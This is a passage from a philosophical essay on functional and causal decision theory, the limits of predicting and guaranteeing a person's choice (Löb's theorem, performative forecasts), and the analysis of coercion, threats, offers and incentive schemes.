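Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed functional decision theory as a way to get the money in all of these cases. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed procedure that selects an act based on an agent's beliefs and goals. In their view, agents should ask which output of this procedure would have the best results, including results that occur because someone else has worked out the same output.

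Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of your reasoning is like the second calculator, so when you imagine yourself taking one box, you should also imagine that the predictor's model of you gave the same answer. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A causal decision theorist evaluates do(my act = a) and holds the prediction fixed. A functional decision theorist evaluates something more like do(my procedure's output = a), so that the act and the prediction change together.

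In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory calculates the same expected payoffs as evidential decision theory, so both recommend taking one box. The two theories disagree about whether to smoke when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene contains no model of the smoker's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes if she enjoys it.

With transparent boxes, the theory recommends leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver is the same kind of choice. Once in the city, a traveller who follows their theory asks what would happen if her procedure's answer were "pay" or "don't pay". In the first case, the driver would almost certainly have foreseen it and rescued her, and she would lose only the fare. In the second, the driver would almost certainly have left her to die. She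 knows she is already safe, but she compares the two answers as if she didn't, so she pays.

This traveller does not need to change herself in the desert, because she can work out that she will decide to pay in the city and sincerely tell the driver so. Since the driver can foresee that decision, it gets her the lift, which other travellers could get only by changing themselves beforehand. In Yudkowsky and Soares's words, such agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". A traveller who hired a hypnotist would have made herself pay, whereas this one considers in the city whether to pay, and counts the lift as a reason to, although she has already had it.

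Yudkowsky and Soares argue in part that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had. This is close to Gauthier's second premise, and the island case counts against it as a general rule. They rely more on the claim that people who follow their theory get more of what they want. They reject Lewis's complaint because the predictor, unlike the demon with the brain scanner, responds to what people will choose rather than how they think, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

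They also object that causal decision theory implies that people should stop following it before a predictor studies them, and they expect a correct theory to imply that people should follow it. Parfit had already rejected that requirement. A theory of rational choice might be true even if people would be better off believing another one, just as people might benefit from a false belief about their health.

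The theory's inventors admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to evaluate an option your procedure doesn't choose. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", that is a mathematical truth, like the sum on the calculators. To evaluate taking both boxes, you have to suppose that this truth is false and work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, still objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this view, if the procedure's output were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

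### The twin

Functional decision theory is perhaps most persuasive in a case with no predictor. You and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. You know that you both reason the same way, and each of you cares only about your own winnings.

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

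Whatever your twin does, you get $1,000 more by defecting. Causal decision theorists and their twins therefore defect and get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and they both get $1 million.

The case is starker if the two of you are copies of one deterministic computer program and receive exactly the same inputs. Unless something breaks, you can't make different choices, however hard you try. If you scratched a word on the wall to prove your independence, your twin would scratch the same word at the same moment. One of you can't defect while the other cooperates, so it seems perverse to defect for an advantage that appears only when you hold your twin's choice fixed. Nobody is rewarding irrationality here, and cooperating does not feel like giving something up after you have already received the benefit.

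Schwarz grants that pairs who cooperate do better, but he thinks the rational choice is to defect, because your choice has no effect on your twin's. His position is consistent but hard to believe when the twins are identical programs. Still, the case is stronger evidence against causal decision theory than for functional decision theory, because evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating. The intuition that you should cooperate also weakens as the twins become less alike, and few people would stake a million on a stranger choosing as they do just because he went to the same school.

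### Schwarz's objections

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that many people in the online rationality community take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. According to MIRI, *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a companion paper in 2019.

Schwarz finds some of functional decision theory's advice insane. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you make a single payment of $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. The theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom approach people whose refusal they foresee. Schwarz answers that this one has already approached you, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

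Schwarz also questions whether followers of the theory do better. Suppose that 100 people who would leave the $1,000 if they saw a million, and 100 who would take both boxes, each face the transparent boxes. The predictor is right about 99 people in each group. In the first group, 99 people get a million and one finds an empty box and takes the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. In the second, 99 people get $1,000 and one gets $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000. But among people who see a million in the box, the two-boxer gets $1,000 more. Schwarz prefers to compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it. A reader of his post objected that if the predictor were infallible, no two-boxer would see the million. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind.

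In another of his cases, followers of functional decision theory seem to do worse on either comparison. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, and he is miserable. A causal decision theorist in his place would have none and be happier.

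Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask agents to suppose only that they themselves are the kind of person who would choose a certain act. That supposition is mathematically possible, and the man could make it without supposing anything about his father. But then it would be harder to explain why you should suppose anything about your twin.

### What a designer should build

Schwarz allows that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lives if they followed functional decision theory. This bears on what an engineer should build, but it does not persuade Schwarz that the acts the theory recommends are rational. What the engineer should build also depends on the agent's environment, since it would be unwise to build a functional decision theorist where somebody punishes such agents.

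An engineer can also change what an agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, she wants their total to be as low as possible. When the other stays silent, silence gives a total of two years and confession gives ten. When the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so even a causal decision theorist stays silent. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission has an ordinary reason to refuse a blackmailer. Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks predictors like Newcomb's practically never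 turn up.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) describes a simulation in which functional decision theory competes directly with its rivals, and also reports that it performs well in classical problems of game theory. Such results could help a parent or someone designing an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed their theory. But the fact that her parents would be glad does not settle whether she should hand over $1,000 once she is safe in the city, unless something like Gauthier's second premise is true.

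A designer who wants travellers to get home could build a functional decision theorist, or a causal decision theorist who feels very grateful to people who rescue her. Both would pay the driver. The functional decision theorist would explain that the driver would otherwise have left her to die, and the grateful one would say that the driver had saved her life and deserved the money. Neither would need to mention that the designer built her to pay.

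## What it would take for an outsider to guarantee an action

A designer can choose how an agent will respond to whatever happens to it, but Mara's brother cannot choose how Mara will respond. He can choose what she reads before Friday, but other things will happen that week which he does not control. In the thread below *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, a commenter described this difficulty by comparing a person to a function f, which takes inputs a, b, c and so on and produces an action. Somebody may know that certain inputs produce the action A, but setting a alone may still fail to produce it, because b and c may turn out differently.

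### Three claims about a letter

Let a be the brother's letter, b whether a former colleague calls Mara on Thursday with bad news about the firm, and c whether Friday's train is late. The call would make her worry about the firm, and if the train were then late, she would also worry about the commute. A reassuring letter works if it addresses exactly what worries her, but reassurance she does not need makes her suspicious.

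| Subject of the letter | No call, train on time | No call, train late | Call, train on time | Call, train late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pay | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| The firm's full order book | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| The order book and working from home | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts |

"The brother can get Mara to accept" might mean any of three things. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

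1. Some combination of letter, call and train leads her to accept: ∃a ∃b ∃c f(a,b,c) = A.
2. Whatever happens with the call and the train, there is a letter that leads her to accept: ∀b ∀c ∃a f(a,b,c) = A.
3. There is one letter that leads her to accept whatever happens with the call and the train: ∃a ∀b ∀c f(a,b,c) = A.

Every column of the table contains "accepts", so for each set of circumstances there is a letter that would get her to accept. But no row contains "accepts" in every column, so none of the letters guarantees that she accepts. The brother might look for a guarantee among other inputs, such as threats and payments.

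What he can achieve without it depends on what he finds out in time. Suppose the chance of the call is 0.3 and the chance of a late train is 0.2, whether or not the colleague rings. If he has to post his letter on Wednesday, he should write about the pay, which works with a probability of 0.7. If he can wait until Thursday night and learn whether the colleague rang, he can write about the pay if she did not and about the order book if she did. The probability of success is then

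0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94.

To be certain, he would also have to know about the train, or stand by on Friday with all three letters in his pocket.

Somebody who also controlled the colleague and the trains would need much less. They would only have to prevent the call and send the letter about the pay. The commenter made a similar point about a superintelligence that shows a person a proof of what they will do while arranging everything else around them. All the arrangements together ensured the action, including some that seemed irrelevant, though it may look as if the proof alone did.

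### What the outsider needs

To guarantee that Mara will accept, her brother must be able to provide some input that would lead her to accept, as the commenter with the kettle allowed. He also needs to know f, meaning what she would do in every column of the table. Two yes-or-no factors give four columns, but twenty give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. He can leave out a factor only if he knows it makes no difference. He can't easily find this out by experiment, because Mara will remember Tuesday's letter when she reads Wednesday's. If her choice is partly random, so that the same inputs could lead to either answer, even complete knowledge of f gives him only probabilities.

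Then he must control the inputs that matter, or have a letter that works whatever those inputs are. Finally, Mara has to stay the same between when he studies her and when she decides. If she thinks further about the job and comes to care less about money, the table describes how she used to decide.

These conditions are easier to meet for some actions than for others. A fire alarm gets almost anyone out of an office, whatever mood they are in. The commenter expected guarantees to hold for more people as the range of interventions and the time available grew, and to hold for essentially everyone well before the interventions included altering anyone's brain. The fire alarm example does little to support this prediction, because nearly everyone already has a good reason to leave a burning building, while people differ greatly over whether to change jobs.

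Nesov replied that a simulator who considers only your response to one contrived input doesn't observe your behaviour as a whole. He thinks of an agent, in the abstract, as all its responses to the inputs that can reach it without warping it. On this view, the brother chooses a row of the table, but the entries in the row depend on how Mara decides. If he drugged her to change the entries, he would replace the function he had studied with another one.

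### Forecasts that the agent reads

The brother could put his own forecast in a letter. Suppose he writes, "You will accept." Whatever probability Mara had given to accepting, she can now take his forecast into account, and she may refuse because of it if she dislikes being predictable.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used people of this kind to argue that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a simpler version of his argument. A predictor has to forecast how someone will vote in a referendum, by writing 0 or 1 on a slip of paper some time before the vote. Let P be the number on the slip and A the vote. The predictor succeeds if

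P = A.

But the voter sees the slip and always does the opposite, so

A = not-P.

Both equations can hold only if P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that. Whatever the predictor writes will be wrong.

The voter needs no special kind of freedom for this. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A short computer program could do the same.

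More knowledge would not help the predictor either. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a predictor who can't find a solution writes 0 by default, after which the voter votes 1. Even a predictor who knew this in advance could not make the prediction correct by writing 1, because the voter would then vote 0. If the predictor has to produce the slip at a fixed time before the vote, the voter only needs time to read it, so the outcome does not depend on which of them can calculate faster, although some earlier philosophers thought it did. A predictor who waited until the voter could no longer react would not really be predicting the vote.

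Rummens and Cuypers nevertheless think that Scriven's conclusion was wrong, because he conflated two kinds of predictability. An observer outside a deterministic universe who knows its initial state and laws can work out what the predictor will write (P) and how the voter will vote (A), and can make a correct forecast of the vote (P\*). There are three unknowns and three equations. The laws give one equation for P and one for A, and the third is P\* = A. The vote is therefore externally predictable. For a predictor inside the universe, the third equation is P = A, so there are three equations but only two unknowns. The laws already determine P and A, and nothing ensures that they match. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism does not imply embedded predictability, the ability of one part of a universe to predict everything that happens in it.

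People inside the universe can still predict a great deal. Astronomers can forecast the position of Jupiter because their calculations have practically no effect on its orbit. Similarly, Mara's brother can write his forecast in a diary, lock it in a drawer and be right. Even a revealed prediction will come true if the agent is what Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist, who always does what someone has predicted (A = P).

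The brother can still control a counterpredictive agent, even though the paradox limits what he can truthfully tell her. If Mara always did the opposite of any prediction revealed to her, he could treat her like Feldman's contrary child and write, "You will refuse." She would then accept regardless of what had happened with the call and the train, so his false prediction would guarantee her acceptance.

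Rummens and Cuypers suggest that most people defy a revealed prediction only under further conditions, for instance if they learn that the predictor is trying to manipulate them, or that the prediction is based on a biological or social influence they would rather not follow. They call this take-it-or-leave-it control, and conjecture that it is an essential part of free agency. A machine can be unpredictable in the relevant sense without being free. And if somebody predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you are no less free because the prediction is right.

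### Why a perfect predictor would fail

Suppose a predictor inside a deterministic universe knows the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time, and calculates without error. It seems that its forecast must be right. But if somebody feeds the forecast to the box with two lights, and the box does not break down, the forecast must be wrong. Since anyone could build the box, the problem seems to lie with the predictor.

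Ismael argues that no predictor inside the universe could know the universe's complete state. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, determines what will happen next, because there might always be another body whose force changes the result. The list determines the future only when combined with the fact that nothing else exists, and nobody can learn that fact by adding items to the list. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some events that can affect the box when it lights up could not have affected the predictor when it made the forecast.

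Ismael thinks the predictor faces an impossible task even apart from physics, because its forecast is one of the causes of the event it is trying to predict. To work out what the box will do, the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, then change the prediction in light of that, and so on. The predictor would have no trouble if someone else supplied the forecast that went into the box.

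In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the predictor does not need to know the complete state. It might collect every fact and guess that there are no others. If the guess is correct, the calculation should give the right answer, and the paradox returns. Dorst also imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could apparently visit every cell and learn the complete state.

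Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael once proposed and later gave up. On the Humean view, the laws of nature summarise everything that happens in the history of the universe but do not make it happen. What the box does is part of that history. So if the box falsifies a forecast that somebody correctly calculated from the right facts, the laws they used cannot have been the real ones. Dorst thinks the forecast's failure is much harder to explain if the laws already exist and govern what happens. It would be as if God had written the whole future on a stone tablet in your garden, and you were bound to misread the line about the box however often you checked it. But the Humean explanation works only if there are no facts about the future yet, and Dorst grants that it is an open question whether this is consistent with relativity.

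The brother's plans do not depend on which of them is right about the laws, since on either account he could not make a correct forecast and show it to a reliable box. But he has a small version of the problem Ismael describes, because however many columns he adds to his table, he also has to know that he has left out nothing that matters. Dorst's objection applies too. If the brother picked by luck a letter that works in all circumstances, he would have guaranteed that Mara accepts, but he would not know it and could not honestly promise it.

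Ismael also compares deciding to an oracle answering the question "What answer are you about to give?" The oracle can't be wrong, so it is free to give whichever answer has the effects it prefers. Other people have to predict Mara's decision from evidence, but she can't get it wrong, because whatever she decides will be her decision. Ismael therefore treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Hieronymi, who separates predicting from deciding, would object to that description, but they disagree less than it seems, because Ismael agrees that evidence does not constrain the answer. Mara still has to choose it on some other basis, such as the pay and the commute.

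### Proofs of what someone will do

Nesov's post considers a superintelligence that shows you a formal proof of what you are going to do, which you can check line by line. Nesov says you can ignore the proof and do something else, even though it seems to leave you no choice. Comparing an agent that follows such proofs with one that defies them shows why this is more than bravado.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 applies to the agent that follows them. It concerns formal systems in which one can prove the ordinary facts of arithmetic and facts about which sentences are provable in the system itself. Löb showed that if one can prove "if S is provable, then S" in such a system, then one can also prove S in it.

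Let S be the sentence "Mara accepts". Suppose the system accurately describes Mara as someone who searches for a proof of S and accepts if she finds one. The system can then prove that if S is provable, Mara accepts. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so if she searches for long enough she will find the proof and accept, regardless of the pay and the commute. If she had instead been searching for a proof that she refuses, and would refuse on finding one, she would have refused on equally poor grounds.

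The proof of the theorem is short, though it takes some getting used to.

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable as well. It is also provable that L is provable, because one can check a proof mechanically. Together these give a proof of S.
3. One can carry out the reasoning of step 2 inside the system. So "if L is provable, then S is provable" is provable.
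4. By assumption, "if S is provable, then S" is provable. Combining this with step 3 gives a proof of "if L is provable, then S".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and by step 2 S is provable too.

An agent that defies proofs follows what Nesov calls the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. If it finds a proof that it will do something, it does something else. Suppose Mara follows this rule and the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If she found a proof in it that she would accept, she would refuse, and the system would have proved something false. So a sound system contains no such proof for her to find. In Nesov's terms, her decision to act differently makes the whole situation in which someone shows her a correct proof counterfactual, meaning that it never happens.

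The chicken rule is useful for artificial agents that choose by proving what would follow from each option. If such an agent could prove early on that it will accept, it could also prove any claim about what would happen if it refused, which is the difficulty Schwarz raised for functional decision theory. The rule avoids this by keeping proofs of what the agent will do out of the system until the agent has chosen.

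A person can still predict what Mara will do by working in a stronger system, in which one can prove that Mara's system is sound. That person can prove that she will find no proof about herself and then work out what she will do instead. The person is in much the same position as the observer outside the universe, as long as Mara does not learn the result.

The critics in the thread were unconvinced by Nesov's reply. One pointed out that if a person sees a supposed proof of what they will do and does something else, the proof was incorrect. This commenter doubted that showing most people a proof could ever guarantee an action, but added that people often wrongly believe they can ignore something. Mara, for example, may resolve to defy every proof but find that she can't when she reads one.

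Another commenter thought that a manipulator able to work out what you needed to hear would have no reason to show you a proof. If it had to show you one, it would look for a proof that you would do as predicted after seeing that same proof. This search must fail with an agent that defies every proof, for the same reason that P = not-P has no solution, and it always succeeds with a fatalist. With someone more selective, it may succeed if the manipulator chooses well. For example, Mara's brother could forecast that she will accept and explain her reasons so clearly that she agrees with all of it. She would probably also have accepted if he had given the reasons without the forecast.

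Nesov answered that the ability to refute a proof about oneself is a central example of something a superintelligence can't decide, as opposed to predict. He seems to be right about proofs that people see and understand. But being able to refute a proof doesn't protect people from someone who keeps the forecast private. It also doesn't help people who go along with any outside proof about what they will do, a policy about which Nesov says only that "that's no way to live". The question is theoretical for now, because nobody can describe a human being precisely enough to prove what that person will do.

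### Forecasts about crowds

Forecasts about large groups can also change the outcomes they predict. If a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made accurate economic forecasts impossible. Two papers from 1954 showed that his conclusion did not follow: Herbert Simon's, on election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, on prices. They proved that under certain conditions a forecaster can allow for the effect of publishing the forecast and still be right.

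*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the share she actually gets once p is public. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Her share can't be less than 0 or more than 1, so R(0) ≥ 0 and R(1) ≤ 1. If R(p) changes continuously as p rises, it must equal p for some p from 0 to 1.

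Suppose the candidate's supporters are more likely to stay at home the safer she looks, so that

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If the pollsters publish a forecast of 80 per cent, she gets 40 per cent, and if they publish 40, she gets 60. The published forecast p matches her result only when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which makes p about 53.3 per cent.

The proof does not apply to the voter in the paradox of predictability, whose response jumps from 1 to 0 with nothing in between. People in a crowd also have to vote one way or the other, and Barrow (1998) objected in *In short* that the theorem Simon used does not apply to discrete systems like choices. This is strictly correct, but if a thousand voters each change their mind at a slightly different forecast, the candidate's share never jumps by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so some forecast must be right to within that margin.

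The objection is more serious if many people react at the same point. Suppose the candidate gets 60 per cent if the forecast is 50 or lower, and 45 per cent if it is higher, because her supporters relax once the forecast puts her ahead. No published forecast is then correct, or even within five points of the result. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics of the 1954 proofs, including Henshel, consider continuous reactions unrealistic and conclude that the proofs rarely apply. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

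Forecasters don't need continuity if they only aim to be right on average. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters who choose partly at random can always learn to match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups of people, without knowing beforehand how people will respond. For example, a box might flash red if you give red a probability below 50 per cent, and green otherwise. If you choose at random between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent each time, it will flash red about half the time, as you forecast. But your forecasts won't help anyone predict which light comes next. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can be right on average in this way and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

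A self-confirming forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters have to know the whole response function R, including how far people will believe them. In the election example, they could instead find the forecast by trial and error if the voters could somehow vote repeatedly. If they started with 80 per cent and published each result as the next forecast, the results would be 40, 60, 50, 55 and 52.5, approaching 53.3. This works because each error is half as large as the one before. If the voters reacted more than twice as strongly to changes in the forecast, the errors would grow.

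Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. With trackers, more than one forecast may come true because people believe it. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect most of the others to, a widely believed forecast that everyone will withdraw comes true, and so does a forecast that nobody will. A forecaster whom everyone believes can then choose what happens and be right either way. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses this problem for AI models that learn to make accurate forecasts. One of its suggestions is that the model treat the response to its last forecast as fixed while choosing the next one, much as the pollsters did. The self-confirming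 forecast it reaches then depends on where it started, not on any goal of its own.

None of these results gives an outsider control over a particular person. The pollsters can be right that 53.3 per cent will vote for the candidate without knowing how Mara will vote. They have some control over the total, since they can produce any result from 80 per cent, by forecasting 0, to 30 per cent, by forecasting 100. But to get any result other than 53.3 per cent, they have to announce a forecast they know to be false, as Mara's brother would have to if she were counterpredictive. To give the candidate 60 per cent, they would announce 40. This might work once, but voters who remember it may not believe the pollsters at the next election, and the pollsters will then have to work out R again.

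## Threats and payments

People who make offers or threats can get others to act without lying to them, unlike pollsters who sway an election with a false forecast. Mara's brother might sincerely tell her that he will pay her rent for a year if she accepts the job, or that he will smash her car windows if she refuses. Either statement gives her a new reason to accept.

### What coercion is

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition. One person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing A if and only if:

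1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

In Mara's case, A is refusing the job. Her brother has coerced her if she accepts partly to save her windows. If she accepts only because the pay is good, he has threatened her but not coerced her. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives a similar example, in which a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Some philosophers, including Grant Lamond, reject the requirement that coercion succeed, because they regard coercion as a technique that people can use well or badly. Their usage is suited to judging the brother's conduct, and Nozick's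 to explaining why Mara accepted.

Nozick's definition covers only influence that works through Q's choice. If the brother ticks the box with Mara's hand, he compels her, because she chooses nothing. Kiener calls both methods coercion, one physical and the other volitional, and some writers on law and politics treat imprisonment as the standard example of coercion. Force works well for preventing people from acting, as Odysseus's ropes did, but it is usually a poor way to get someone to perform a particular action. Mara's brother could keep her away from her old office by locking the door, but to get her to do the new job well, he needs her to choose to do it.

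### Telling threats from offers

In both threats and offers, someone says they will do something if and only if the other person acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could be a robber's demand or a drug company's price. You can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. If Mara's brother says he will pay her rent only if she takes the job, and he wasn't going to pay it otherwise, he is making an offer. If he says he will smash her windows if she refuses, he is making a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off than if he had proposed nothing.

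Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. He showed this with the case of an owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does A now. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

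Others have tried to avoid this appeal to preferences. Alan Wertheimer thought that a threat proposes to leave people worse off than they have a right to be, and that it coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. David Zimmerman used a baseline he considered morally neutral, and argued that some offers coerce. Suppose an employer offers a starving man on an island a job at a miserable wage. The man is better off with the job. But if the employer has stopped anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the man could have earned on the mainland. One could equally say that the employer coerced him by preventing him from leaving, and then exploited him with the offer.

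A warning can also resemble a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, discusses an employer who says the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather keep the factory open and commits to closing it only to influence the vote. An employer who would prefer to close, and says so only to inform the workers, is warning them. Because the difference is in the employer's reasons, the same words could have the same effect on the vote in either case, and the workers may not know which they have heard.

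### Choosing under threat

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, considers throwing cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would choose this for its own sake, but any sensible captain does it to save the ship and crew. Aristotle calls such actions mixed, though "more like voluntary actions", because they are worth choosing at the time and the captain moves his own limbs. He contrasts them with compulsion, in which the cause is outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. He also considers a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something shameful. Like the captain, the man compares two bad outcomes and picks one, though people may disagree about whether to call his action voluntary.

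If Mara accepts the job to save her windows, she too makes a decision. She weighs the pay, the commute and the windows, and decides on that basis. Her brother has done something serious to her by making one of her options worse, but she still has to compare them.

Harry Frankfurt thought this was true of most threats but not all. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout on his work from the same lecture course, he distinguished duress from coercion. People who hand over a wallet because it seems the most reasonable thing to do are acting under duress, but they make their own choice and remain responsible for it. Frankfurt reserved "coercion" for cases in which the victim has no choice because the threat arouses a desire too strong to control. His example is a man with a pathological terror of bees who will do whatever someone demands to avoid a single sting, even if he thinks it would be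 more reasonable to accept it.

Frankfurt also concluded that an offer can be coercive if it arouses an irresistible desire that the person would rather not act on, such as a longing for fame. He thought it makes no difference to people's freedom whether the pressure on them comes from another person. For example, he saw no reason to think that a traveller who avoids a road because someone threatens to start an avalanche is less free than one who avoids it because the snow is loose.

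Few other philosophers accept that coercion requires an irresistible desire. *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress* (2018) argues that coercion by threat cannot be reduced to overwhelming motives, and that its wrongs lie in the relation the coercer creates with the victim. An example in White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017) supports this. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who does not hand in his reports, but may not threaten to slash his tyres. The employee might find the second threat much easier to resist, so the strength of the pressure can't explain why only that threat is wrong.

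White's own explanation is that coercers make their victims responsible for something that is the coercers' own responsibility. The brother already ought to leave Mara's car alone. After his threat, it is up to her to make sure that he does, by taking a job. This account depends on her still being able to make her own decisions, since he could not shift the responsibility onto someone who had no choice.

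Frankfurt could reply that he was asking when a threat removes responsibility, not what makes it wrong. The man with the bees is a good example for that question, but an unusual one, because most people who give in to threats are in the captain's position. This man's fear moves him whatever he concludes, so the threat affects him more like the drug that made Mara reckless than like a new fact to consider.

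### When an incentive is enough

After the letter about the firm's troubles, accepting was worth 44 to Mara and refusing was worth 50. Her brother can get her to accept with a payment worth more than 6 to her, or with a threat that makes refusing worse by more than 6. If she thinks there is only an even chance that he will keep his word, the payment or the harm has to be worth more than 12. So the incentive must be large enough by her own preferences, given how likely she thinks he is to follow through, and she must act on those preferences.

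Promises of payment usually cost money when they work, whereas a person who makes a threat loses something only when it fails. But a promise can also work without costing any money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, studied an outsider who wants to influence the players of a game and can only promise to pay them if certain outcomes occur. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid any move or fine anyone. They call a set of promises a k-implementation of an outcome if it leads rational players to that outcome and the outsider then has to pay at most k. They assume only that rational players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another strategy is never worse, whatever the other players do, and is sometimes better.

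The stag hunt is a simple game to try this on. Ann and Ben each decide whether to hunt stag or hare, without knowing what the other will do. Either can catch a hare alone, but it takes both of them to catch a stag. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ann hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

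Both would like to share a stag, but each wants to hunt it only if the other does. If Ann thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q to her and hunting hare is worth 3, so she should hunt stag only if q is at least 0.75. If each thinks the other is less likely than that to hunt stag, both will hunt hare.

Now suppose that an outsider promises 4 to anyone left hunting stag alone.

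| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Ann hunts hare | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

Ann now gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So both hunt stag, and since neither hunts alone, the outsider pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a general formula for the price of getting players to a particular outcome z in a finite game:

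k(z) = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

To find the price of an outcome z, you work out the most each player i could gain by switching to some strategy xᵢ while everyone else kept to z, and add these amounts up. The price is zero for exactly those outcomes in which nobody would gain by switching alone, which game theorists call Nash equilibria. Both hunters hunting stag is one such outcome, and both hunting hare, which Ann and Ben like less, is another. An outsider could therefore also lead them to hunt hare at a price of zero, by promising 2 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Getting Ann to hunt stag while Ben hunts hare would cost 4, because she could gain 3 by switching and he could gain 1. Getting both psychological twins to cooperate would cost $2,000, because each gains $1,000 by defecting on a cooperator.

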